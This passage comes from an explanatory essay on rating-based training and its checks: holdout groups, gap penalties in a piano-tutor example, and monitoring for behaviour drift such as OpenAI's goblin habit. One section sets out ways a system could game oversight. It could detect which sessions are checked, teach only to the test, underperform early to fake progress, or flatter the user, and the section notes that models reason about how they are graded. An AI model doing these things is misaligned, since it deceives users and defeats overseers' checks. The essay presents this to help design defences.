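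With these invented numbers, only the threshold changes which video ranks first. The threshold also mattered in the real service, where multiplying by the probability alone didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

The researchers compared the new recommender with the old one for over a month. Five-star survey answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, and users dismissed 3.03% fewer items. The likes and dismissals are better evidence than the survey answers because they weren't part of the new reward.

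These gains are small, though they could matter on a very large service. The method's bigger limitation is that all the evidence comes from people whose tastes the recommender may have changed. If the recommender had led someone to be satisfied with less, she would have given more favorable survey answers and more likes.

Asking at random times also doesn't ensure that people answer. Most of the survey answers were high, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to respond about things they enjoyed. Microsoft's older *Pattern 15A* (2021) warns of a different bias, in which people with moderate views don't respond, and recommends adding other data when a company finds such a bias.

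### Keeping some users on an older version

Christakopoulou and colleagues kept the same randomly chosen users in each group throughout their test. Keeping the groups fixed lets a company look for slow changes in users that a one-day comparison would miss. The users on the old version, often called a *holdout group*, show what would have happened without the update.

A holdout group can also show whether the lessons or the learners have changed. Suppose a piano company keeps a random group on January's program for six months while everyone else gets the updates. It then gives some learners from each group a lesson from the other version. The average ratings might look like this:

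| | Lesson from the old version | Lesson from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Learners kept on the old version | 4 | 4.5 |
| Learners used to the new version | 5 | 5.5 |

An ordinary comparison between the groups would suggest that the update raised ratings by 1.5 points, from 4 to 5.5. The table shows that better lessons account for only 0.5 points of that rise. The other point comes from the learners, who now rate even the old lessons more generously. They may have lower standards or better ears, and the company would need a skill test to find out which.

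The old version costs money to maintain, and if the updates are better, the holdout group gets worse lessons for half a year. The comparison also becomes unreliable if one version loses more of its unhappy learners than the other.

Another option is to show the same person both versions and let her choose. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people who corrected a simple agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. The software then generated a new policy that better matched the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the new one. The researchers had told them that an update might make the agent worse.

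When the new policy was worse overall, people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched on a board that brought out the difference. People seem to need help to notice when their feedback has made the policy worse. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking people whether they found that help useful won't show whether it worked.

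Solomon and colleagues used the game's true score to choose the revealing board. A developer who trains a system on how skilled users feel has no such score, so the unaided tests matter here too.

### Telling people about the help

The piano company could disclose the corrections. A general notice that the program "may assist your playing" probably wouldn't be enough, since people who knowingly used ChatGPT on logic problems still overestimated their scores. The learner would get more information if the program marked each corrected note on the screen after the piece and let her hear what she actually played.

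The company could ask her to rate her skill both before and after showing her the hidden help. If she answers 6 and then 4, the difference estimates how much the help added to her first rating. Liang and colleagues use the same design, but with a simulated outcome instead of a real one.

Showing learners the corrections may reduce the benefit, because beginners might find thirty red notes as discouraging as thirty audible mistakes. However, most people who tried the brain-controlled games preferred the one with visible help. A company could also let learners choose at the start whether they want corrections, which would respect their wishes without interrupting every piece.

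### A penalty for the piano program

These checks can also become part of the reward. In her first session, the learner rates honest practice 4 and secret correction 6. She plays 60% of the notes correctly either way, but with secret correction she hears 90% correct, so the gap between what she hears and what she can play is 30 percentage points instead of 0.

Suppose the company subtracts a penalty *c* for each percentage point of gap:

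reward = rating − *c* × gap.

Honest practice then earns 4, and secret correction earns 6 − 30*c*. Honest practice is the better choice when *c* is more than 2/30, or about 0.067 rating points per percentage point of gap.

| Penalty per point of gap | Secret correction | Honest practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 |

In this example, the learner's rating is always the percentage she hears as correct divided by 15, so each percentage point of correction adds 1/15, or about 0.067, to her rating. The same threshold therefore works however much the program corrects, even if it corrects every note.

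Real ratings are unlikely to rise by the same amount with each correction. If correcting the first five wrong notes in a hundred raises her answer by one point, each of those corrections adds 0.2. With a penalty of 0.1, the program would keep correcting those five but stop correcting most of the others.

The digital piano records which keys the learner presses, so the company can calculate this gap for every session. Most products have no such record. For example, a writing assistant's developer would need sessions without help to learn what users write alone. Comparing sessions with and without help would also penalise open, useful help. On the piano, it would penalise slow practice, because the learner plays better slowly than at full speed. The piano company can avoid this by counting only the help she can't see.

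The penalty stops the program from gaining reward by secretly correcting her mistakes, but it doesn't directly reward teaching. A program with a short horizon could get just as much reward by letting her repeat them. The company could add a reward for improvement in her unaided tests.

### How a system could game the check

Suppose the company checks and penalizes only one session in ten. If the program can't detect which sessions are checked, the penalty has to be ten times as large, or more than 0.67 per point. If it can, it can correct notes only in the nine unchecked sessions. It would then average 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, close to the 6 it would average with no checks.

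A simple program could learn to recognize checked sessions from an accidental clue, such as checks always happening on the first of the month. More capable models may work out which sessions are checked. Researchers at OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or overseen during part of their training. The company should therefore choose the sessions to check at random, hide the selection from the policy, and make those sessions look like any others.

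The program could also teach only what the test covers. If every test uses the same ten pieces, it can drill those until the learner scores 95% on them but still only 60% on an unfamiliar piece. Using new pieces for each test would prevent this, but someone has to choose them and make sure they are equally hard. A bonus for improvement could also lead the program to give poor advice before the first test, so that the learner shows more progress by the second.

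The penalty does not apply to praise. If the program tells the learner that she has a rare gift, she may answer 6 even though she hears exactly what she plays and the gap is zero. To detect this, the company could ask her how many of the next hundred notes she expects to get right without help, then let her try. If she says 95 and gets 80, she has overestimated herself by 15 notes, whether praise or correction caused it.

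Once a company trains a program on a test, the program may learn to exploit the test's faults, so good results become weaker evidence. Christakopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this by judging satisfaction with a separate model from the one that supplied the reward. The piano company could likewise keep some tests out of training and use them only to decide whether to release an update.

### Watching for changes in behaviour

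A company can also monitor its system's behavior for changes that nobody planned a test for. A fall in the share of responses containing edits led Cursor's team to discover that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions. For the piano program, useful measures would include corrections per session, compliments per session, and how often a session ends right after a success.

Some changes are harder to spot. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. No test score had dropped. A single goblin could seem charming, and users couldn't tell how many other people were seeing them too. OpenAI noticed the pattern only by counting words across many answers, after users had complained about the model's overfamiliar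 tone and a safety researcher had asked for the creatures to be included in the count.

The company later found that answers in a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage that personality was higher for answers that mentioned them. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality, and later training on the models' own outputs may have helped it spread.

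This reward encouraged a style and, as far as OpenAI describes it, didn't come from users' ratings. But ratings of novelty could also encourage a verbal habit, since each user might find a phrase fresh even if the system had used it with many others. An alarm for sudden jumps could miss the habit if it grew slightly with each version. Comparing every version with the same old one would make the total change easier to see.

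OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The company had to tell that model, in its standing instructions for the coding tool Codex, to avoid them.

### What companies say they do with ratings

After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users in a trial liked the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its expert testers. Under those rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April 2025 release.

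Three months later, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer at the time. It didn't explain what had changed, so outsiders can't judge whether ratings still reward flattery. The company also said it cares less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people did what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. People return to products they have become dependent on as well as to useful ones, so return rates need to be checked against an outside measure, just as thumbs-up ratings do.

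Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user of its consumer products presses thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. The company first removes the link to the user's identity, and it doesn't combine the feedback with their other conversations.

Not linking a user's ratings to each other protects her privacy, but it makes some checks harder. To find out whether someone who liked a piece of advice in March regretted it in June, a company has to know that both answers came from the same person. It could ask a small group of volunteers for permission to keep that link, although volunteers may not be typical users.
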